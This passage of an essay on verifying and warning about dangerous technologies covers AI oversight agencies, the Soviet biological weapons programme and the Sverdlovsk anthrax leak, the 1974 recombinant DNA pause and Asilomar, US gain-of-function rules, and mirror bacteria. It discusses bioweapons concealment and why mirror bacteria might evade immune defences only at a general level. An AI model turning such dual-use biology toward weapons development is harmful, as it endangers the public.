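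That access would be hard to get, for a reason Horowitz and Kahn do not raise. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, which are among the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Those five choose which of their plants to offer for inspection and may withdraw them at will. Carlson and colleagues add that the IAEA usually cuts these inspections first when it is short of money. An AI agency would therefore need powers that the IAEA has never had over the strongest countries, and the United States and China could each veto any attempt by the Security Council to enforce the agency's findings.

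Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used technologies. This would be easier to arrange and would suit most uses of AI. It would work less well for a developer that keeps its most capable model for itself, because product standards do not necessarily give anyone the right to inspect a model that is not for sale.

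## The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but no organisation is responsible for checking that members comply. Britain's original draft included verification and a ban on weapons research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to University of Maryland slides on the history of the Soviet programme (2013). A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

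The Soviet Union violated the treaty from the start. It was embarking on a "massive expansion" of its programme when it signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

### Biopreparat

Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation that the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974. Davis (1999), who had worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, put its size at 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff in *Nuclear Blindness*. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The Ministry of Defence also ran its own laboratories, with perhaps another 15,000 staff.

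Biopreparat also deceived its own staff. The University of Maryland slides describe two layers of cover story. Local people were told that an institute did civilian research, and some employees were told that it secretly worked on defences against biological attack, which the Convention allows. Only a few employees, such as 30 of the 4,200 at one virus institute, had clearance to know that the purpose was offensive. Many others must have guessed, and one of the programme's senior scientists remarked that only a child could have failed to, but their guesses were much less useful to a foreign government than documents or names would have been.

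Western governments were making little effort to look for the programme. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and Davis recalls that governments then closed intelligence desks, moved or retired their specialists and cut budgets. He blames a belief that only nuclear weapons mattered. In 1979 a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

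In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident somewhere in Russia. Early in 1980 it added that an explosion at a secret military site near Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, had released anthrax spores in April 1979. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by inhaling spores.

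Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that American analysts went back to their satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited. The United States had collected this evidence months earlier, but its analysts seem to have understood it only once rumours gave them a place and a date.

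The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) records what an intelligence committee had concluded by March 1980. The committee found that the facility had released more of the disease agent than peaceful work would need, and that there was a "high probability" that a weapons programme was still active there. The State Department dissented from the second conclusion. It accepted that the accident pointed to weapons stocks, but did not think anyone could infer current production from it.

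Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet physicians visiting the United States in April 1988 gave the fullest version of this account. They said that an outbreak among livestock south of the city had led to 96 human cases. Infected meat had made 79 people ill, 64 of whom died, and another 17 people had caught skin infections and survived.

### Why the meat story was believable

The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. Meselson doubted the CIA's explanation and for several years considered the Soviet one at least as plausible.

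There were reasonable grounds to doubt an airborne release. Anthrax had been present in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and Soviet vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. People had also gone on falling ill for about six weeks, although inhaled anthrax was usually thought to cause symptoms within two to six days. American analysts supposed that the later deaths came from eating meat from contaminated cattle. Some victims should then have had intestinal anthrax, but Meselson saw no sign of it in the intelligence reports. Those reports relied mostly on second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

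The agencies had also raised a false alarm. During the 1980s the United States accused Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". Investigators, including Meselson, found the charge unsubstantiated; the yellow spots looked like bee droppings. Scientists who had followed that case had good reason to discount the agencies' next accusation. Even an escape of spores from Compound 19 would not have proved a violation of the Convention, which permits work on vaccines.

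The best argument against the meat story came from the Soviet figures. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum for the CIA's deputy director, Einsel (1988) accepted that the account was "plausible" but pointed out that two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults and no household had more than one case. Families share meat, so this pattern looked much more like an accident that had exposed people at work. The whole Soviet Union normally had about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year, yet one city had supposedly had 79 in six weeks. The Soviet side replied that the head of the household got the largest portion and that drinking had weakened men's stomachs. That might explain why most victims were men, but it hardly explains why nobody else in their households fell ill.

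Meselson and the colleagues who attended the 1988 meetings thought the Soviet physicians had made a plausible case that needed more evidence, and Meselson kept asking to visit the city. That was reasonable, but he was less justified in telling a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

### The defectors and the president

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described an enormous organisation that was developing genetically engineered pathogens, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010).

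Kremlin papers that Hoffman published show how the Soviet leadership prepared for the questions it now expected. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister objected that there had been no accident and that exchanging information would contradict years of denials, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. On 14 May the American and British ambassadors formally protested. Biopreparat helped write the reply, and its deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, took it to the Foreign Ministry. According to the University of Maryland slides, the deputy foreign minister who received him said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". The Soviet foreign minister later assured his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons.

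The American and British governments moved slowly even with such a good witness. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about five weeks after Pasechnik defected and did not mention the weapons programme. Both governments preferred to settle the matter privately, partly because Gorbachev was losing power and they did not want to weaken him further. Their experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, about 15 months after the defection. Their hosts lied about what they showed them, and the experts left more suspicious than they had arrived.

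In February 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told Bush that the American accusations were correct. In April he ordered an end to the programme. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying of Sverdlovsk that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Alibekov, who had been a senior official in the programme, defected to the United States that autumn, took the name Ken Alibek and described what he knew of it.

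Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, yet the military and the KGB kept the evidence from him. He recalled that the official explanation at the time blamed a dog for spreading the disease. According to the slides, only four people in Gorbachev's government knew everything about the programme, and a memo to Gorbachev from one of them contained disinformation.

These warnings gave the West little lead time. The Soviet Union already had biological weapons when it signed the Convention, so any later warning came too late for the basic capability. Pasechnik's warning was early only for the genetically modified agents, which the Soviet Union had ready by about 1990 but never stockpiled. The country's collapse probably did more to prevent stockpiling than the private diplomacy did.

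### Mapping the victims

Yeltsin had offered no details about Sverdlovsk, and the chairman of his disarmament committee publicly doubted that the infection had come from the compound. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) settled the question by mapping the victims. Most had been in a line downwind of the compound, as expected if the wind had carried spores from it, rather than wherever people ate the meat suspected of causing the outbreak.

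The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The team, which included a Russian doctor who had treated patients in 1979, started from an official list of 68 dead. The government had used this list to compensate the families. The team checked it against gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, surviving hospital lists and interviews with relatives, and identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived.

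The investigators knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including survivors. Nine lived and worked well away from the others, but relatives said five of the nine had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home every evening, so they had probably breathed in the spores there during the day. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April.

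The team then mapped where each of the 66 had probably been during the daytime that week. They placed most people at work, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. This put 57 of them in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived inside it, and counting them at home brings the total to 60, or 91%. Counting them this way slightly favours the airborne explanation, but the share is still 86% without them.

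Weather records from an airport 10 km away date the release to 2 April. Between the reservists' first class and the first illness, that was the only day the wind blew along the strip, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed wind from that direction. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 km from the compound.

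If contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, animals should have fallen ill before people. The earliest livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, a day after the first human case. Other papers mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, but the team found no record of a diagnosis. A single release could explain all the deaths, even though the outbreak lasted six weeks. Old experiments on primates had shown that inhaled anthrax can take from 2 to about 90 days to appear, and the longest delay among the people who died in Sverdlovsk was 43 days. Russian pathologists had also published autopsy findings that showed the victims had inhaled anthrax.

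| | US intelligence in the 1980s | Soviet account of 1988 | Meselson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Hundreds | 64 | 66 identified |
| How people caught it | Mostly by inhaling it, some later from food | From meat and sick animals | Almost all by inhaling it |
| Origin | Military facility | Livestock south of the city | Military facility |

American intelligence was right about the origin but far off on the number of deaths. The Soviet account came close to that number but was false about almost everything that mattered.

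Meselson called the result "definitive proof", as The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported. The map proved only where the spores came from. According to the study, nobody had yet learned what the compound was doing with them. The team estimated that the release was small enough to be consistent with legal research on defences. American weapons specialists "hooted" at this estimate, Wampler and Blanton report, and Alibek said that the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. People involved in the programme later blamed the accident on maintenance staff who had failed to replace a filter.

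### Why laboratories give so little away

From outside, a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Both need dangerous microbes, secure buildings, equipment for growing cultures and trained microbiologists. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but microbes multiply, so inspectors can't detect a diversion by comparing records with stock. A country can also keep spare factories for wartime that look civilian or idle until they are ordered into production. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's institutes, but any test that identified them as weapons sites by their appearance would also have flagged much of the world's pharmaceutical industry.

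The scale of the Soviet programme was a better clue. In a 1986 pamphlet, the Defense Intelligence Agency argued that it was too large for any peaceful purpose. The agency was right, but its argument depended on a judgement about how much defensive research is reasonable, and readers who distrusted the Reagan administration could easily judge differently. Wampler and Blanton think the administration exaggerated its charges about Sverdlovsk but understated the programme as a whole.

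The clearest outward sign of the programme was an accident that had already killed dozens of people, and even then outsiders argued about its cause for more than a decade.

### How insiders mislead

A defector can reveal the purpose of a secret programme, which a photograph cannot. But defectors may want asylum, money or a war against the government they fled, and even an honest one may know only part of the programme. Alibek's claims about biological warheads for long-range missiles are still disputed. Davis wrote that missiles with these warheads were available before 1985. The University of Maryland slides state that they never existed, that American intelligence does not believe they did, and that Alibek did not mention them when officials debriefed him.

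The United States has also used false insiders. From about 1965 to 1971, according to the same slides, it fed the Soviet Union misleading information about its biological weapons, partly through a recruited Soviet military intelligence officer. After 1969 it claimed through this deception to have secretly kept its programme. If Soviet leaders believed this, the deception may have encouraged the Soviet programme that the West later struggled to find. No available Politburo document mentions the deception, so its effect is unknown.

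The most damaging case is that of "Curveball", the codename for an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted biological weapons laboratories. The Germans passed on his account in almost a hundred reports but did not let American intelligence officers question him before the war. Satellite images showed a wall where he had described trucks driving in and out, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the mobile laboratories to the Security Council as fact, and the invasion followed in March. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that Curveball had made the story up, and he admitted it in 2011.

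The story was easy to believe because Iraq had hidden a real biological weapons programme behind civilian organisations before 1991. In 1999, Davis reported that United Nations inspectors still had no confidence that Iraq had given it up. Pasechnik, by contrast, told governments something they had mostly stopped expecting to hear.

The main difference, though, was in how their claims were checked. British officials questioned Pasechnik at length, experts visited the institutes he had described, and a second, more senior defector gave his own account. Any of these checks could have exposed Pasechnik if he had been lying. Curveball's hundred reports all relied on his word alone, and when satellite images contradicted him, analysts found reasons to discount the images.

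### Verification talks in 2026

The Soviet case is often used to argue for inspections, as in the University of Maryland slides, which describe how a state cheated for 18 years on a major arms treaty that had no verification. The slides also contain some evidence that inspections would have had an effect. By November 1986 the Soviet leadership was planning to destroy its stockpiles and weapon-filling equipment because it expected a separate chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors to its sites. But it let the advanced research continue, and that research would have been easier to pass off as defensive.

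The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to open sites to one another, and visits over the next two years confirmed what the defectors had said. Russia then demanded lengthy agreements on definitions and procedures before anyone could enter its military laboratories, and asked for access to American military laboratories overseas. The arrangement had ended by 1996. Foreign inspectors have never been inside the three main military sites, and the work done there since 1992 remains unknown.

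Members of the Convention negotiated a protocol on verification from the second half of the 1990s until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The remaining system relies on countries' declarations about their biological facilities and research. The United States says in a working paper that these declarations "do not constitute verification", and the Soviet Union used its own to claim falsely that its programme was purely defensive.

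In 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification on the agenda. The group decides by consensus. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and so did two more sessions in 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, at least informally, by the end of August.

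There has been less progress on verification than that figure suggests, because the draft does not create any inspections. It proposes another working group, open to all members, to discuss what verification might involve. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes disputes over what the new group may discuss and whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the legal issue, and Iran and Russia have objected to the general direction of the talks.

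The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and has five days to finish. UN secretary-general António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the Convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the delegates cannot agree on the whole report, none of them has to stand by the paragraphs already accepted.

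## Recombinant DNA and the 1974 pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Molecular biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s, mostly in California. While they were still developing the method, some of them began to fear that it could create new diseases. In July 1974 they publicly asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments, although the method had not harmed anyone and nobody knew whether it could.

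### From a postponed experiment to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which would copy them each time it divided. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that escaped bacteria might spread the genes of a cancer virus from person to person. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked it over with colleagues and dropped that part of the work a few months later.

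Some of the evidence was reassuring. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and by early 1973 researchers had seen no change in their cancer rates, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Berg had his staff tested and found that all had antibodies to the virus, though none was ill. But cancer can take decades to appear, and nobody had studied what SV40 genes would do inside living bacteria.

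Berg's restraint did not slow the method down. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme called *Eco*RI cuts DNA so that it has sticky ends, which attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Mertz used the enzyme to make the SV40 hybrid, then sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria, although doing so might have made her the first person to clone a gene. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put recombinant plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance into bacteria. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another.

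Boyer described the result that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire. "Now we can combine any DNA," an audience member called out. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards, and the next morning the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In one version of the letter, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that some of the new molecules "are potentially hazardous". The wording in the published version was "may prove hazardous", which better reflected what was known.

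The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By the time it met in April 1974, other laboratories were requesting plasmids, and some wanted to do the tumour virus experiment Berg had given up, as Time's *Doomsday* reported. Berg was "really shocked". He later told Discover that the committee had concluded it did not really know whether there was any danger.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The eleven signers also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee that would oversee experiments on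 the hazards and write guidelines. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. That can be true only of open research, since the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to apply recombinant DNA to weapons. The pause was fairly easy for open laboratories to keep because few groups had mastered the method, many of them relied on Cohen for plasmids or Boyer for the enzyme, and both men had signed the letter. But it came three years after Pollack's call, and for most of that time the warning had restrained only Berg's laboratory, while the method went from laborious to easy.

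### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists, roughly 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed to let most of the work resume, under precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

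| Estimated risk | Example | Physical containment | Bacteria and carriers of the DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | Ordinary |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted entry, no drawing up liquids by mouth, cabinets for work that creates a spray | Ordinary, until safer ones are available |
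| Moderate | DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses | Gloves, and low air pressure so that air flows inwards | Much less able to grow outside the laboratory |
| High | New drug resistance in the most virulent human pathogens | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested and unable to spread |

Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference judged a few experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

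The last column of the table covers biological containment, which was a newer idea than physical containment. It uses bacteria, or carriers such as plasmids, that cannot survive if they escape, whereas physical containment keeps bacteria in the room. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment on the second day, and one group stayed up that night designing a safer carrier. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama later bred a weakened *E. coli* that needed nutrients it could not get in the human gut.

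Under the NIH guidelines of June 1976, no more than one cell in 100 million of such a strain could keep the foreign DNA going outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10 survivors

A 10-litre spill of the weakened bacteria would leave about 100,000 alive. Laboratories using them therefore still needed gloves and airlocks, and large cultures needed stricter rules than small ones.

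On the last morning, only four or five people voted against the Asilomar statement, among them Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter. NIH's new advisory committee adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The 1976 guidelines kept the principle but were stricter in places. According to Time, they required P-4, the highest of four physical containment levels, for work with animal tumour viruses. The Asilomar statement had put much of that work at moderate risk.

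### What the scientists were guessing

The participants at Asilomar knew that the method worked and that certain viruses cause tumours in animals. They also knew that *E. coli* exchanges genes with other gut bacteria, some of which cause disease. They did not know whether animal genes would function in bacteria or whether foreign DNA would help or hinder a bacterium's survival. Berg and colleagues called the estimates of risk "difficult and intuitive".

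Some of the guesses followed from a plausible argument. DNA from mammals and birds was more likely than DNA from frogs or flies to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so the conference treated it as riskier. But Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, thought one working group had matched precautions to hazards arbitrarily.

Better evidence was available about the strain of *E. coli* that laboratories used, K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had been living in culture ever since. Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments at Asilomar that suggested K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Anderson asked which members of one working group had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little. The conference moved too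 fast to absorb the experimental evidence, and specialists did not dismiss the idea that K-12 could turn into an epidemic pathogen until a 1977 meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts. By then researchers had completed more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA with no sign of harm.

### The polyoma experiments

The Falmouth meeting did not settle Pollack's original worry, that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes might pass them to their human host. The NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led a direct test, published in 1979. They used polyoma, a relative of SV40 that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in rodents but does not infect people.

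The team inserted the complete DNA of polyoma into a plasmid and put the plasmid into weakened K-12 bacteria. They worked in a maximum-containment laboratory because the rules they were testing required one. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then later checked the animals' blood for polyoma antibodies, which would reveal an infection even in a mouse that never looked ill.

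None of the mice that received bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA became infected. The purified plasmid did not infect mice either, but the viral DNA did once the researchers cut it out of the plasmid with an enzyme. This showed that the mice were susceptible and the cloned genes still worked, but the bacteria had not delivered the genes in a usable form.

The results were less reassuring when the team used a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to carry two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. Injecting these phages infected some mice, though far less efficiently than injecting polyoma itself. Critics took this as evidence that cloning could open a new route of infection, although laboratories already handled polyoma routinely and putting its genes into bacteria had made them less infectious.

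Finding no infections does not prove that the risk is zero. If none of 100 animals is infected, the true infection rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of animals. The test was much more sensitive than that because each mouse received far more bacteria than a laboratory worker would be likely to swallow. But polyoma was only one virus, and the test did not cover antibiotic resistance or toxins.

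NIH first loosened its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, a few months before the polyoma papers appeared, so the Falmouth conclusions and other expert reviews must have influenced that decision more than the polyoma results did. The polyoma results supported the next step, in January 1980, when NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment.

### Early warning or false alarm

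Supporters of the pause regard it as a successful early warning. The scientists spoke up before anyone was hurt, stopped only the experiments that worried them most, and asked from the start for research that could prove them wrong. The Asilomar statement called for greater protection at first and for changes as risk estimates improved, and NIH roughly followed that approach.

Others think experts in infectious disease could have corrected the alarm much earlier. Researchers spent years competing for scarce high-containment laboratories to guard against a danger that turned out to be slight. The lack of accidents fits both views, because there would have been none whether containment worked or was never needed. The polyoma experiments are better evidence, because researchers gave animals the bacteria that containment was meant to keep away from people.

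The warning about tumour virus genes in K-12 was close to a false alarm, but under the cost-loss rule even a very small probability of harm would have justified the pause, because it delayed a limited set of experiments by about seven months and the feared loss was an epidemic of cancer. By 1978 the probability looked much smaller, and the restrictions had become more of a burden because researchers were cloning medically useful genes, such as the gene for insulin. The same rule then favoured relaxing the restrictions. The case for strict rules on dangerous pathogens and toxin genes was stronger throughout, and the K-12 results did little to weaken it.

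### Scientists as judges of their own field

Berg chose the guests at Asilomar, and most of them worked in the field they were judging. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, but the conference did not formally discuss it. The group's *Dealing With Experts* added that some scientists' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly.

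The scientists had an interest in playing down the danger, yet at first they overestimated it. Mertz and Berg gave up experiments that could have made them famous. But the scientists also had an interest in being seen to act. On the third evening of the conference, a panel of lawyers warned the participants about lawsuits and said that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement the next day.

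The scientists' interest in avoiding outside control was plainer in 1977, when Congress was considering laws on recombinant DNA. Berg (1977) sent a fellow signer, Daniel Nathans, a letter with four drafts of a new public statement and wondered whether they would need it if the bills failed. He also hoped to persuade an academy committee to oppose legislation. By then the evidence did support looser rules, but the people presenting it to the public also stood to gain from those rules.

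A different weakness, raised by Anderson's question, was that molecular biologists knew how to join genes but not how gut infections spread. Most of the specialists who did know were less worried, so a broader meeting might have reduced the false alarm rather than caught dangers the scientists had missed.

The organisers invited 16 journalists on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. The coverage that followed was alarming, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to study them. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, so public involvement did not lead to the ban many scientists had feared. *Asilomar Goes Underground* finds that local laws in the Boston area multiplied even as fears of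 the hazard receded, because biotechnology companies and their investors liked predictable rules.

Weapons were the most serious omission. One working group, which included Richard Novick, a campaigner against biological weapons, thought that military use might be the greatest danger and wanted the conference to call for a treaty against it. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said in his opening remarks that the method was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but he ruled the subject out of the discussion. The final statement left out the group's appeal. Cobb also finds no sign that the organisers considered inviting Matthew Meselson, an expert on both biological weapons and the enzymes that cut DNA, who later mapped the Sverdlovsk deaths.

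Baltimore explained that weapons were left out because the participants were split over whether any research should be off limits in principle. The organisers could also have pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later, and an American arms control official soon assured Baltimore that it covered new kinds of weapon. But the Convention had no inspectors, and a conference of people who published their work could do little about secret research. Leaving weapons out made agreement easier, but it meant ignoring the actors least likely to observe a voluntary pause.

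### American rules since 2025

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) noted in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that Asilomar and the Convention turned 50 within weeks of each other. About 300 people, from a wider range of professions than in 1975, attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme.

By then the argument had moved on to "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new properties, such as spreading more easily. The Covid-19 pandemic intensified the argument, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered NIH and other federal funders to pause or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. The government announced a permanent policy in July 2026.

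Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) describes new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. They prohibit federal funding for seven types of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. They also rule out reviving extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 influenza virus, and building "mirror life", hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules. Earlier rules focused on particular pathogens, but these seem to apply to all of them. Researchers and universities must identify risky projects themselves, and an independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will review them. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

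Even some supporters of tighter regulation dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Federal agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance.

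The scientists who called for the 1974 pause named experiments that any molecular biologist could recognise, and they tied the pause to a meeting that would reconsider it. A broad, vaguely defined ban is likely to produce more false alarms, and it makes the experiments that could expose them harder to fund. There is still a good argument for such a ban, because some fears are dangerous to test. Rowe and Martin could test theirs safely because polyoma does not infect people, but a scientist who tests whether a human virus can become more contagious may create a more contagious virus.

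NIH is replacing the 1976 guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy that would cover all biological hazards, not only recombinant DNA, and cut paperwork for low-risk research. The public had until 19 October to respond.

The original guidelines bound only laboratories with federal funding, and the government still relies heavily on conditions attached to its funding. The gain-of-function policy does not cover privately funded research, and covering it would require a new law. A separate policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA also applies only to federally funded buyers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which urges Congress to extend the checks to all other buyers in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

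## Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning against building mirror bacteria, which would be living cells made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules. No such bacteria exist, and nobody yet knows how to make them. Some of the scientists had hoped to build one. The molecular biologists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA research in 1974 had also held back from their own experiments, but they already had a working method.

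### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things almost always use only one form of each such molecule. DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars, and proteins consist of left-handed amino acids.

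A mirror enzyme should work as well as the natural one, provided the molecules it acts on are mirrored too. But biological molecules interact by fitting together, and a mirror molecule usually fits a natural one badly, like a left glove on a right hand. If scientists reversed every handed molecule in a bacterium, the cell should grow normally in a flask of suitable food but interact very strangely with everything outside the flask. Evolution could not produce such a cell because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

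This mismatch first looked like a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that would not interfere with other life. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to choose daring ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund and settled on mirror bacteria, according to Stephen Ornes's article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That year, the foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

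An earlier warning came in a 1992 letter to *Science*, which predicted that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. Smith (2025) quoted the letter in *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject. Nobody followed it up with a thorough study for about three decades. Ornes reports that in 2019, the year of the grants, the charity Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine biosecurity risks, including this one.

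### The argument of 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) first considers what mirror bacteria could eat. A mirror bacterium could not easily use most natural sugars, but many nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* grows well on those alone. These nutrients are present in soil, in fresh water and inside animals.

Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. It detects them with sensors that fit molecules on their surface. It also cuts up their proteins and displays the pieces, which helps to trigger antibodies. If the sensors do not fit mirror bacteria and the bacteria's proteins resist cutting, the bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed their host, even without toxins. Plants and other animals also rely on handed molecules to detect infection,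 so a single strain might infect a great many species.

Outside the body, single-celled predators and viruses called phages kill vast numbers of bacteria. Phages could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and predators might be unable to digest one. Mirror bacteria could therefore spread like an invasive species and keep reinfecting people, crops and wildlife. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they did not predict that this would happen.

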